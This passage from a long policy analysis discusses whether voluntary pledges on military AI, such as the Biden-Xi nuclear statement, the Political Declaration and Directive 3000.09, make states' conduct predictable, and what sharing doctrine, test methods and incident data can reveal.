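| Costly published reform | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

Evidence is informative to the extent that a careful state is likelier than a careless one to provide it. Lifting an estimate from 50% to two-thirds takes a ratio of two to one. The endorsement's ratio is about 1.2 to one, so it can change a navy's decision only if the navy was already about 63% confident. The reform's ratio is 3.5 to one, which is enough for a navy that began at about 36%. But if 35 careless states in 100 were willing to carry out the reform, instead of 20, an estimate that began at 50% would only just reach two-thirds. The reform therefore has to be painful enough that few careless governments would carry it out.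 Whether defence ministries' directives are painful enough depends on how far they change budgets and orders.

In this example, refusing to endorse is more informative than endorsing. Nearly every careful state endorses, so a state that refuses is probably careless, and the estimated probability that it is careful drops from 50% to 20%. A widely accepted norm might therefore reveal something about the states that refuse it, even if it reveals little about those that endorse it. But the 20% estimate depends on the assumption that states refuse because they are careless, and those that refused at A Coruña may have had other reasons.

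### What the model leaves out

The two calculations do not fit together perfectly, because the Bayesian one treats each state as careful or careless by nature, while in the game a well-meaning navy rushes if it doubts its rival. So A has to judge both whether B is well-meaning and whether B trusts A. Suppose A sees a 78% chance that B is well-meaning and, if it is, an 80% chance that B trusts A. The chance that B will test carefully is then about 62%, which is below the threshold, and A should rush after all. One side's costly reform may therefore achieve nothing unless the other side makes a similar one. This is an argument for joint and public promises, because each government then knows what the other has heard.

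A also has to guess B's payoffs. Both navies might call the situation a coordination problem while B's admirals privately value getting ahead at 5. Repeated dealings can change the payoffs too, because a government that expects to need trust next year has more to lose by cheating now.

The model also treats a state as a single person who either tests or doesn't, but a shipyard behind schedule may skip trials that its ministry ordered. Even well-tested boats can fail, so a navy that puts the chance of careful testing at 78% should have less confidence than that in the boats.

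### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a promise that cannot be checked about nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, as quoted in Firstpost's *Biden, Xi agree humans, not AI, should dictate nuclear weapon use* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that they also agreed that the risks of military AI needed careful attention.

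The wording is narrow. The leaders affirmed a need for human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they neither defined human control nor promised any particular conduct. A government could let AI search for incoming missiles, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a reply, and still maintain that the president had decided, even if the president had a few minutes and no other source of information. Some readers have taken the commitment to be wider. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, but the White House sentence does not mention execution.

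Participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI have tried to close some of these gaps. In a response published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao argues that governments should show that human control is real rather than just assert it, because the person in a supposedly supervised system often does little more than approve the machine's recommendations. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggests that the two countries also pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That pledge would be more useful than the existing one but much harder to believe, since an attacker could gain a great deal by breaking it in secret.

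The main risk of breaking the 2024 commitment is that software allowed to launch a government's missiles could start a nuclear war by mistake, and the government could be destroyed in the reply. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) points out that some of the dangers are inherent in machine learning, so a government could not count on engineering them away. Either government would therefore have a strong reason to keep people in charge even if it expected the other to cheat. This differs from the case of the two navies, where care was worthwhile only if the rival was likely to be careful too. A real promise would matter most from a government that feared losing its leaders and communications in a surprise attack, because it might still be tempted to automate its retaliation.

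The political risks are smaller. Wilson (2024), in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*, stressed that the statement was not binding and that a formal agreement might not follow. Biden was about to leave office and would have faced little political penalty for a later breach, and Xi does not face competitive elections. Neither leader visibly gave anything up to make the statement. The most likely penalty would come from the rival state. If American intelligence learned that China had automated its launch decisions, the United States might prepare its own forces to launch faster, which would leave China less safe. But the breach would be in software inside one of either state's most secret systems, so the chance of discovery may be low.

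Each side could therefore infer rather little about launch decisions, because neither had much doubt to remove. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the agreement did not arise from any fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and called human control a "straightforward proposition", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). If American planners had already been 95% sure that China would keep people in charge, and the statement was as easy to make insincerely as the bare endorsement in the table, it should have raised their confidence to about 96%.

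China's half of the statement was probably more informative than America's. The United States had already declared a policy of keeping a human "in the loop", and Biden had repeated it only weeks earlier (Liang 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). China had not said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and it had just objected to similar language in the REAIM Blueprint. An American analyst could reasonably infer that Beijing now found human control acceptable as official policy, at least in a bilateral statement, but could infer almost nothing about China's early-warning software or how much time a Chinese leader would have to question its output.

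The two leaders also made the statement jointly and in public, so each government knows that the other has accepted the principle and can quote it back if a worrying report appears. This may have made human control of the launch decision a focal point for the two countries, even though the statement did little to change what each believed about the other's plans.

### Its standing in 2026

Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement, but neither has made it a firmer commitment. Both declined to support the more detailed UN resolution on the subject in December 2025. In November 2026, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* noted that governments had found it relatively easy to disavow AI launch decisions but had not formally renounced them. By then New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic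 nuclear forces, had expired without a successor.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional operations. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike is plainly a major military operation.

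The new understanding is also weaker in one respect. Biden and Xi had affirmed human control, whereas Bessent spoke only of human involvement, which an officer could satisfy by passing on a machine's recommendation. Bessent also referred to "major" operations, but said in the same interview that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A drone boat's decision to fire a warning shot would be covered by the second version but not the first. A Chinese planner would need to know which version applied to work out what American boats may do off Luzon.

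Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. At their Washington summit in September, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described much the same division in Shenzhen. Trump's resistance may make his agreement slightly more informative, since a leader who dislikes limits on AI is less likely to accept one out of habit. But other governments know of the agreement mainly from a Treasury secretary's television interview, and they would learn considerably more from a joint text that defined "major" and "involved". Trump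 and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

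## Whether pledges change military orders, purchases and testing

Any agreement Trump and Xi reach in Miami will change how a drone boat off Luzon behaves only if somebody changes its software, its operator's training or its orders. The same is true of the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents. Diplomats endorse them, but engineers, contracting officers and watch officers would have to carry them out, and most of those people will probably never read them.

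For example, the Declaration's measure on being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways would have to pass through roughly seven steps before it affected a boat.

| Step | What it would mean for the boat | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| National directive | The ministry orders that every autonomous boat have a working stop command | The order copies the pledge's vague wording |
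| Responsible official | A named person must reject boats without one | The post is vacant, or its holder answers to whoever wants the boats soonest |
| Purchase contract | The supplier must build the command and let the navy check it | The navy signed the contract before the order existed |
| Testing | Engineers try to stop the boat in heavy seas and under jamming | The programme is late, so they test only in calm water |
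| Legal review | Lawyers ask whether the boat can obey the law of war in its intended use | Commanders later use it for something else |
| Training | Operators learn when the command will not work | The software changes and the course does not |
| Rules of engagement | Orders state when an operator must stop the boat | The orders leave it to an operator who is watching twenty boats |

If each of the seven steps had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all seven would work with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. In practice the steps are not independent. A ministry that takes testing seriously probably also fills its posts, which makes it more likely that all seven work. Testers can also catch a fault that the contract missed, so one failed step need not ruin the result. Still, a rival who is certain that a pledge is sincere should be much less certain about how the boat will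 behave.

### Why routines are easier to forecast than promises

A state's behavior is easier to predict from rules in its military manuals and contracts than from a promise, which a leader can drop in a television interview. To drop a test requirement, officials have to rewrite manuals, amend contracts and retrain people, some of whom will object or talk to journalists.

Routines can persist even when they harm the government that follows them. In *Essence of Decision*, his study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison noted that Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, without camouflage, although Moscow wanted the sites kept secret. American analysts recognised the layout in aerial photographs. A navy's routines for drone boats leave less obvious evidence, such as tenders, job advertisements, budget lines and course syllabuses,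 but analysts can collect it for years.

Outsiders may be studying the wrong rules, because both main American policy documents of 2026 on military AI provide for a classified annex.

### The American directive

The most detailed public example is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it by hand. By that standard, an American official could say that a person was involved even when a boat had picked its own target.

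Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. In the first, they and the research chief check that there are plans for realistic testing and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. In the second, they and the acquisition chief check the test results, the training and the final legal review. If the algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment change substantially, the weapon must go through the whole process again. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and regional commanders may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

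The directive's exceptions matter as much as its requirements. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a US Navy surveillance boat without weapons. Four categories of weapon are also exempt from senior review, including supervised systems that select equipment as targets to defend a drone vehicle or vessel. An American drone boat designed to fire by itself on an approaching Chinese drone boat could therefore enter service without senior officials' approval, as long as an operator could intervene. That encounter is close to the one a watch officer off Luzon most needs to predict.

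The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Even then, testing and the legal review remain compulsory for every weapon the directive covers.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. As Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or officials had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. So more than ten years after the directive was first issued, a foreign analyst could describe the procedure without knowing whether any weapon had gone through it.

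### Which came first

The directive took effect on 25 January 2023, about three weeks before the United States launched the Political Declaration. It replaced the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which already had sections on testing and on the review of autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive also repeats five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Five of the Declaration's ten measures, including those on bias, testing and deactivation, are nearly the same as these principles. The United States had largely turned its own policy into an international text, so the Declaration cannot be the cause of American compliance with it.

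The same check on dates applies to Britain and China.

| Country | Text | Date | Could the 2023 norms have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | First Directive 3000.09 | November 2012 | No |
| United States | Ethical principles for AI | February 2020 | No |
| United States | Revised Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | No |
| Britain | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | June 2022 | No |
| Britain | *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) | November 2024 | Possibly |
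| China | Position paper on autonomous weapons | April 2018 | No |
| China | Position paper on military uses of AI | December 2021 | No |

Britain's 2022 policy set out principles for military AI and opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". The defence ministry's manual, JSP 936, turned the principles into instructions for staff and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The Declaration, which Britain had endorsed a year earlier, might have influenced the manual, but the ministry was carrying out its own 2022 policy and would probably have written it anyway. The ministry also created the senior posts more than a year before the A Coruña summit recommended something similar.

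In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain implements its policies. They also describe anxiety in Westminster about "kill switches" in American technology. Even after a British official certifies a system, an update from a foreign supplier could change what it does.

China's papers are diplomatic statements, not orders to its forces. In the 2021 paper, China urges states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, but it names no responsible official, test or waiver. In the 2018 paper, it defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon so narrowly that the weapon must, among other things, be impossible to switch off. A Chinese drone boat that searches for its own targets would fall outside that definition if it had a stop command. China has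 no publicly known equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so American analysts can only guess what a Chinese shipyard has to prove before it delivers a boat.

### What evidence of an effect would look like

If the Declaration changed any government's conduct, it most likely did so in states that had no policy on military AI before they endorsed it. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states in November 2024. No published study appears to measure how many of them then adopted a directive, created a legal review or rewrote their contracts.

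Counting policies before and after endorsement would overstate the Declaration's effect, because armed forces everywhere were buying more AI and many would have written rules anyway. In an invented example, 10 of 50 endorsing states required legal reviews of military AI before they signed and 25 did three years later, a rise of 30 percentage points. If the number in 50 similar states that never signed rose from 4 to 12, or 16 points, the Declaration could account for at most the remaining 14 points.

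Even those 14 points might have another cause. Governments that were already planning a policy may have been more willing to sign, so a researcher would need several years of data from before 2023 to see whether the two groups were already diverging. NATO adopted its own principles for responsible AI in 2021, so the researcher should compare allies with allies as far as possible. Endorsing states also promise to publish information about what they do, and some would release rules that were already years old. To avoid counting these as new, the researcher would have to date each rule by when it took effect.

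A written rule is only the second step between a pledge and a change in practice, so better measures come from later steps, such as contracts with test clauses, programmes that officials delayed or rejected, and operators who completed a course. Most governments do not publish these. It will also become harder to tell whether a pledge led to a policy, because other bodies now offer similar advice. In October 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published Lopez Conte's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* for governments writing defence strategies, and a ministry that adopts a policy next year might have taken it from there.

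### The United States changes course

The United States wrote the Declaration and then elected a government with different priorities, which makes it a hard test of whether the pledge lasts. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, told its staff in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. It listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in a statute.

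Directive 3000.09 is not a statute. The strategy does not mention it, and it is unclear whether the board could set the directive aside. The 30-day target is also hard to reconcile with the directive's requirement that engineers retest a weapon whose behaviour changes. Both can be met if the newest models are used only in offices and planning cells, but a boat whose software changed every few months would need almost continuous testing.

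In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went further by giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordering a review every year after that. It also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the accompanying guidance, in which Biden had repeated the promise to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear weapons. The rescission does not reverse the nuclear policy, which also rests on other statements, but it leaves outsiders with one fewer written source for it.

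Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline in a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trigger such accidents by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

The directive was still in force in late March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still current. The Pentagon could have issued a restricted version, which American law would require it to report to Congress's defence committees within 30 days, but no one would be required to tell China.

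So far, the national rule has lasted better than the international one. Joint work on the Declaration stopped within a year of the change of government. The directive, which dates from the Obama administration, survived Trump's first term with small changes and was still in force more than a year into his second. One likely reason is that other institutions had come to rely on it. Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and notification of any waiver under the directive. The directive's future is less secure. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it has a fixed revision cycle for the first time, so foreign analysts will know when to look for changes, but a forecast based on the current text may hold for only a year.

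A rule may stay in place but be neglected. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, as reported in Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The audit also found that the office in charge of oversight was 70% understaffed and that nearly half of the plan for responsible AI was unfinished, according to *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times. These are failures at the second step in the table, where a rule exists but too few people are assigned to apply it.

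The audit was also useful to foreign governments because anyone abroad could read the result, even though American auditors had checked American programmes for domestic reasons. No international norm provides this kind of verification, but it exists only in countries whose legislatures can investigate their armed forces and publish what they find.

Congress may yet make parts of the directive harder to abandon, because a president cannot cancel statutory duties with a memorandum. Liang's (2026) *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill stresses human judgment and responsibility while largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details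 of its safety testing, but does not spell out what human judgment requires.

The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is to have some of the powers of an armed service. Directive 3000.09 gives most duties for design, testing and training to the existing services and agencies, so if the new command buys its own boats, someone will have to assign it those duties.

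### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can impose limits too. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was willing to adapt its terms for the Pentagon but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon rejected these limits on 27 February 2026 and later designated the company a supply-chain risk.

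The dispute shows that this government accepts limits from statutes and from its own policy, which it can rewrite, but not from a company. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the Congressional Research Service found no public indication that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model inside autonomous weapons, and a government can refuse a supplier's veto while keeping strict rules of its own.

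The June memorandum turned that position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. With limited exceptions, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Courts have disagreed about the action against Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld another by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

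The Pentagon's preferred contract term, "any lawful use", excludes less than it may seem to, because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law. A use that breached the directive could still be lawful. The parties may also mean different things by the words they are arguing over. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

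Had Anthropic's limits stayed in its contract, foreign governments would have had some evidence about what American weapons did not contain, because the terms were published and Anthropic was ready to defend them in court. Anthropic might also have noticed a breach. But the Pentagon was willing to turn openly on a leading supplier to keep its freedom of action, and a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude from this that it meant to use that freedom, or at least to have it available.

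### Voluntary guidelines for companies

Companies also affect conduct when they design a system, before any ministry tests or buys it. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues on these grounds for a shared framework of responsible behaviour for industry, which UNIDIR is developing. The peace research institute SIPRI (2026) brought officials and companies together in Stockholm in September to discuss how to build the law of war into design and purchasing. It plans to recommend ways for states to turn their legal commitments into standards and guidance for industry.

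Such guidelines could influence even militaries whose governments have not endorsed any pledge. If a company that sells drone boats to a dozen navies gives every boat the same stop command and documentation, those navies become somewhat easier to predict. But this works only among customers of the same suppliers, and the American and Chinese navies buy their boats from different companies.

The American policy of 2026 also separates the promises a company can make into two kinds. A company that promises to test thoroughly and document a system's limits gives the Pentagon a better product, and the June memorandum calls for rigorous testing. A company that promises to refuse certain uses, however, could lose its contracts. Governments could protect the first kind of promise by writing it into their purchasing terms. American law already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing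 the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A supplier that had to pass such an assessment to win a contract would have a reason to follow the guidelines even if its managers did not know about the Political Declaration.

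## What states learn from sharing doctrine, test methods and incident data

A test clause in an American contract for a drone boat helps a Chinese officer predict the boat's behaviour only if the officer knows that the clause exists and roughly what it requires. The clause may make the boat more reliable either way. Governments can share this information without admitting inspectors. In the proceedings of a 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, Shoker and colleagues argued that because states lack full information about one another's capabilities and intentions, steps such as sharing incident reports and evaluations could make their behaviour more predictable.

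### From disclosure to forecast

Definitions are the least sensitive thing a government can share. Suppose Beijing announces that it has no lethal autonomous weapons. An American analyst might conclude that Chinese drone boats need a person's approval to fire. But China's 2018 paper describes such weapons as ones that nobody can switch off, so a boat that fires by itself but can be switched off wouldn't count. If China circulates a list of its terms with explanations, foreign analysts can see that the announcement doesn't rule out such a boat, and their forecasts become less reassuring but more accurate.

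There is a precedent in cybersecurity. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had no shared vocabulary for it, so they agreed to exchange lists of their national terms, as Puscas describes in a 2024 report for UNIDIR. Shared definitions help but are not essential, since governments developed confidence-building measures for space without agreeing on what a space weapon is.

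Published doctrine narrows the range of conduct that other states have to expect. Suppose a Chinese officer sees an American drone boat lose its radio link and thinks it equally likely to stop, turn for home or continue its mission. The US Navy then publishes a rule that such boats stop. If the officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the boat follows the rule, and would otherwise still consider the three actions equally likely, the estimated chance that it will stop rises from 33% to 80% (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3). The officer can therefore learn a good deal from the rule without fully trusting the US Navy. Chinese crews can also correct the estimate by watching what the boats do each time one loses its link.

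People who write doctrine for a new weapon are partly guessing. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states struggle to know how a new technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until they have fought with it. They thought international dialogue could speed up the learning.

Test methods are useful mainly to engineers. Suppose the US Navy publishes a test for whether a boat's software mistakes grey hulls for open water in fog. Chinese engineers run the test on their own boats, find the fault and fix it. American captains can then expect fewer strange approaches from Chinese boats, although China has promised and disclosed nothing. The lack of inspectors hardly matters here, because the Chinese engineers can check for themselves whether the method works.

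A navy that reads a rival's detailed test programme also has less reason to rush its own boats into service, a danger that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre raised in a 2021 CNAS paper. But this benefit does depend on the navy believing that the rival is actually carrying out the programme.

Incident reports can help both engineers and commanders. If a government reports that one of its autonomous boats misidentified a hull in fog, other navies can look for the same fault in their own boats. Their officers also learn that a similar approach may be a malfunction rather than an attack. Totals are harder to use than individual reports. Suppose a careful navy has ten accidents in a year and reports eight, while a careless one has 40 and reports two. The published totals would make the careless navy look four times safer, even though it had four times as many accidents.

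### The measures on offer

Puscas sorts confidence-building measures into three types. Transparency measures include exchanging policies, giving notice of rocket launches and inviting foreign experts to launch sites. Cooperation measures include naming contact points, consulting one another and training officials from other countries. Constraint measures limit what states may have or do. The Vienna Document, for instance, limits how often its participants may hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops. Governments have promoted constraints mainly in bilateral and regional agreements.

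Horowitz and Scharre concentrated on the first two types when they discussed the risk of accidents, and offered the measures as ideas to examine rather than as recommendations. They also proposed rules for encounters between autonomous systems. Their main measures for sharing information are these:

| Measure | What other states could learn | Drawback | Horowitz and Scharre's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
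| Leaders publicly stress testing | That the government sees the risk of accidents | It may say so and do nothing | This costs sincere states nothing, and spending on test centres makes the words more convincing |
| Publish test procedures | How the armed forces test a system before using it | Rivals learn to field better weapons | Describe the process and leave out technical details |
| Agree on test standards | What counts as adequate testing | Nobody can enforce or verify them, and they may improve rivals' weapons | The gains are modest, but states reveal little and give up nothing |
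| Share civilian safety research | How to find and fix faults | The knowledge has military uses | Choose the topics carefully |
| Hold talks between armed forces | How a particular system will behave in a disputed area | Talks are hardest to arrange when trust is lowest | Rivals have managed it before |
| Hold talks between academics | How foreign experts see the risks | The participants cannot commit their governments | The risk is low, and some may enter government later |

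Publishing test procedures would extend existing US practice. The United States encourages other countries to review whether new weapons are lawful but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons.

In 2013, a UN expert group on space suggested that states ask who will be able to confirm that a government has carried out a given measure. For most of the measures in the table, foreigners could confirm only the visible part. They could read a test manual, for example, without knowing whether any engineer had followed it.

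### How governments rated the measures

UNIDIR put ten possible measures to government delegates at a closed workshop at the end of May 2024. The delegates came from all of the UN's regional groups. Six of the measures came in two versions, so there were 16 options to score. Delegates rated each option twice, once for political acceptability and once for the good it would do, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high). These are the average scores for 13 of the options:

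| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in writing such strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Bring experts together on AI misuse and proliferation, including in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
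| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Pay for or sponsor training in legal reviews of weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on high-risk uses and how to treat them | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
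| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Only two of the 16 options, the expert meetings on misuse and the military talks, scored at least 3.4 on both scales. The military talks bear more directly on predictability because officers would discuss cases in which an autonomous system might start a crisis and explain how their own side would see each case.

Delegates thought that agreeing on which uses of AI are too risky would help most, but they were less sure governments would accept it. Puscas suggests the implied commitment put some of them off, because the agreement could take the form of a joint declaration. A national strategy was the most acceptable option, perhaps because it carries little political risk for a government. New institutions scored low partly because of fears of duplication, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation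 discussions".

Delegates also seemed more willing to help other countries than to describe what their own countries did. They rated training people to carry out legal reviews as more acceptable than publishing the steps of their own countries' reviews. They rated sharing good testing practices higher still, but a government can choose which practices to share.

The survey's published results don't give the number of respondents or name any countries, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 may mean nothing. "Impact" covered any positive effect, so a delegate may have valued a national strategy because it would improve their own ministry. The survey was also conducted before American policy changed in 2025.

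### What disclosure can give away or leave out

A rule that helps an officer predict what a boat will do can also help an enemy defeat it. Once Chinese crews know that American boats stop when they lose their radio link, they know they can stop the boats by jamming it. The US Navy could keep a different rule for wartime, but then the published rule would be least reliable in a crisis, when officers on both sides might be unsure which rule applied.

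Supporters reply that states can begin with practices that are not sensitive. Argüello (2026) makes this case in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, a paper based on remarks to the UN meeting in Geneva in June. Argüello wants states to aim for "practical predictability", which does not require them to trust each other fully. The model is the nuclear field, where operators review one another's safety practices and run joint exercises without necessarily disclosing secrets. For military AI, Argüello proposes a basic package for all states, including shared terms, templates for incident reports and exercises in which governments rehearse their response to a malfunction.

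Argüello also points out that most countries will buy military AI rather than build it, and may not fully understand what they are buying. A supplier might keep access to a system and update it remotely. Even an honest government cannot accurately describe a system it doesn't understand, so helping it question suppliers and track updates should make its disclosures more useful to others. This is a good argument for helping many of the states that have endorsed voluntary norms. It is less relevant to the United States and China, whose engineers know a great deal about their own systems and whose governments have more to hide.

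Governments can also publish selectively. A ministry might describe its most careful test programme and omit the one it rushed, without stating anything false. Self-reporting can also contain honest mistakes, as the annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention sometimes do when officials are short of time or agencies fail to coordinate. But a long habit of reporting creates some pressure to continue. Puscas notes that other governments have reacted sternly when a state suddenly stopped its established reporting on its nuclear activities. States have no such habit for military AI yet, but if they reported on it for many years, one that stopped would at least alert its rivals.

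Test results may not carry over to battle even when a government reports them in full. Suppose an autonomous boat completes 300 test encounters without a dangerous error. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. But this holds only for encounters like those in the tests, and an enemy will look for conditions the engineers never tried, such as a new kind of jamming. If one encounter in ten at sea involves such conditions, and the boat makes a dangerous error in half of those, its overall error rate is at least 5%.

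Publishing the test conditions along with the results would be a partial remedy. Shoker and colleagues recommend system cards, documents in which AI companies disclose a model's risks. A navy could write a similar document for a drone boat, listing the weather, traffic and interference in which engineers had tested it. Foreign captains would then know when to keep their distance. But they could also work out what the engineers had not tested, so a navy would probably leave out the most important entries.

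The objection Horowitz and Scharre took most seriously is that better testing gives rivals better weapons. Careful testing adds time to a programme, but a rival that copies a proven method does not have to invent its own and may field a working weapon sooner. They advise states to share only a general account of how they organise testing. This limits the benefit as well as the danger, because a chart of which office approves which test would not have helped the Chinese engineers find the fault in fog.

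Shoker and colleagues argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so states can share the first and keep the second to themselves, as AI companies often do. This separation works better for chatbots than for weapons. A chatbot can know nuclear physics and still refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but a boat that no longer mistakes warships for open water is both safer in peacetime and deadlier in war. Sharing therefore makes most sense for faults that cause accidents but would give little advantage in battle if fixed, such as those in software that avoids collisions with merchant ships. For faults in recognising targets, a government has to judge whether it has more to fear from a rival's accidents or from the rival's competence. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this choice but do not settle it, and the answer probably changes as war becomes more likely.

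### Voluntary reports on military spending

Military spending is less secret than AI, and governments have long been able to report it voluntarily. In 1981 the United Nations created a standard form for states to do so each year. *Military Expenditure*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the form grew out of failed proposals to cut such spending. Its purpose gradually shifted to building confidence through transparency.

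More than 40 years later, about a third of the UN's 193 members take part. According to the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), 64 governments had reported by the time the 2023 edition was issued, 57 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Late reports added five governments in 2023 and three in 2024.

France was the only one of the five major nuclear powers among the 62 states that reported. Greece and Türkiye both reported, as did Armenia, but Azerbaijan, India and Pakistan did not. The missing reports matter less for the United States and Britain, which publish detailed defence budgets at home, than for China and Russia, which reveal less.

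The reports also contain less information than their number suggests. Seven governments gave a single figure for all their military spending. Eight sent a "nil report", a form meant for countries with no military expenditure, including Kuwait, which has an army, a navy and an air force. Australia used the most detailed form but recorded all A$14.07 billion of its procurement under "other", leaving the lines for aircraft, missiles and ships blank.

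The form has a line for "development, testing and evaluation", where Australia reported spending A$825 million. A similar line for military AI would show rivals roughly how much a government spends on testing, and that figure is harder to fake than a statement of principle. But they would not know what the government had tested.

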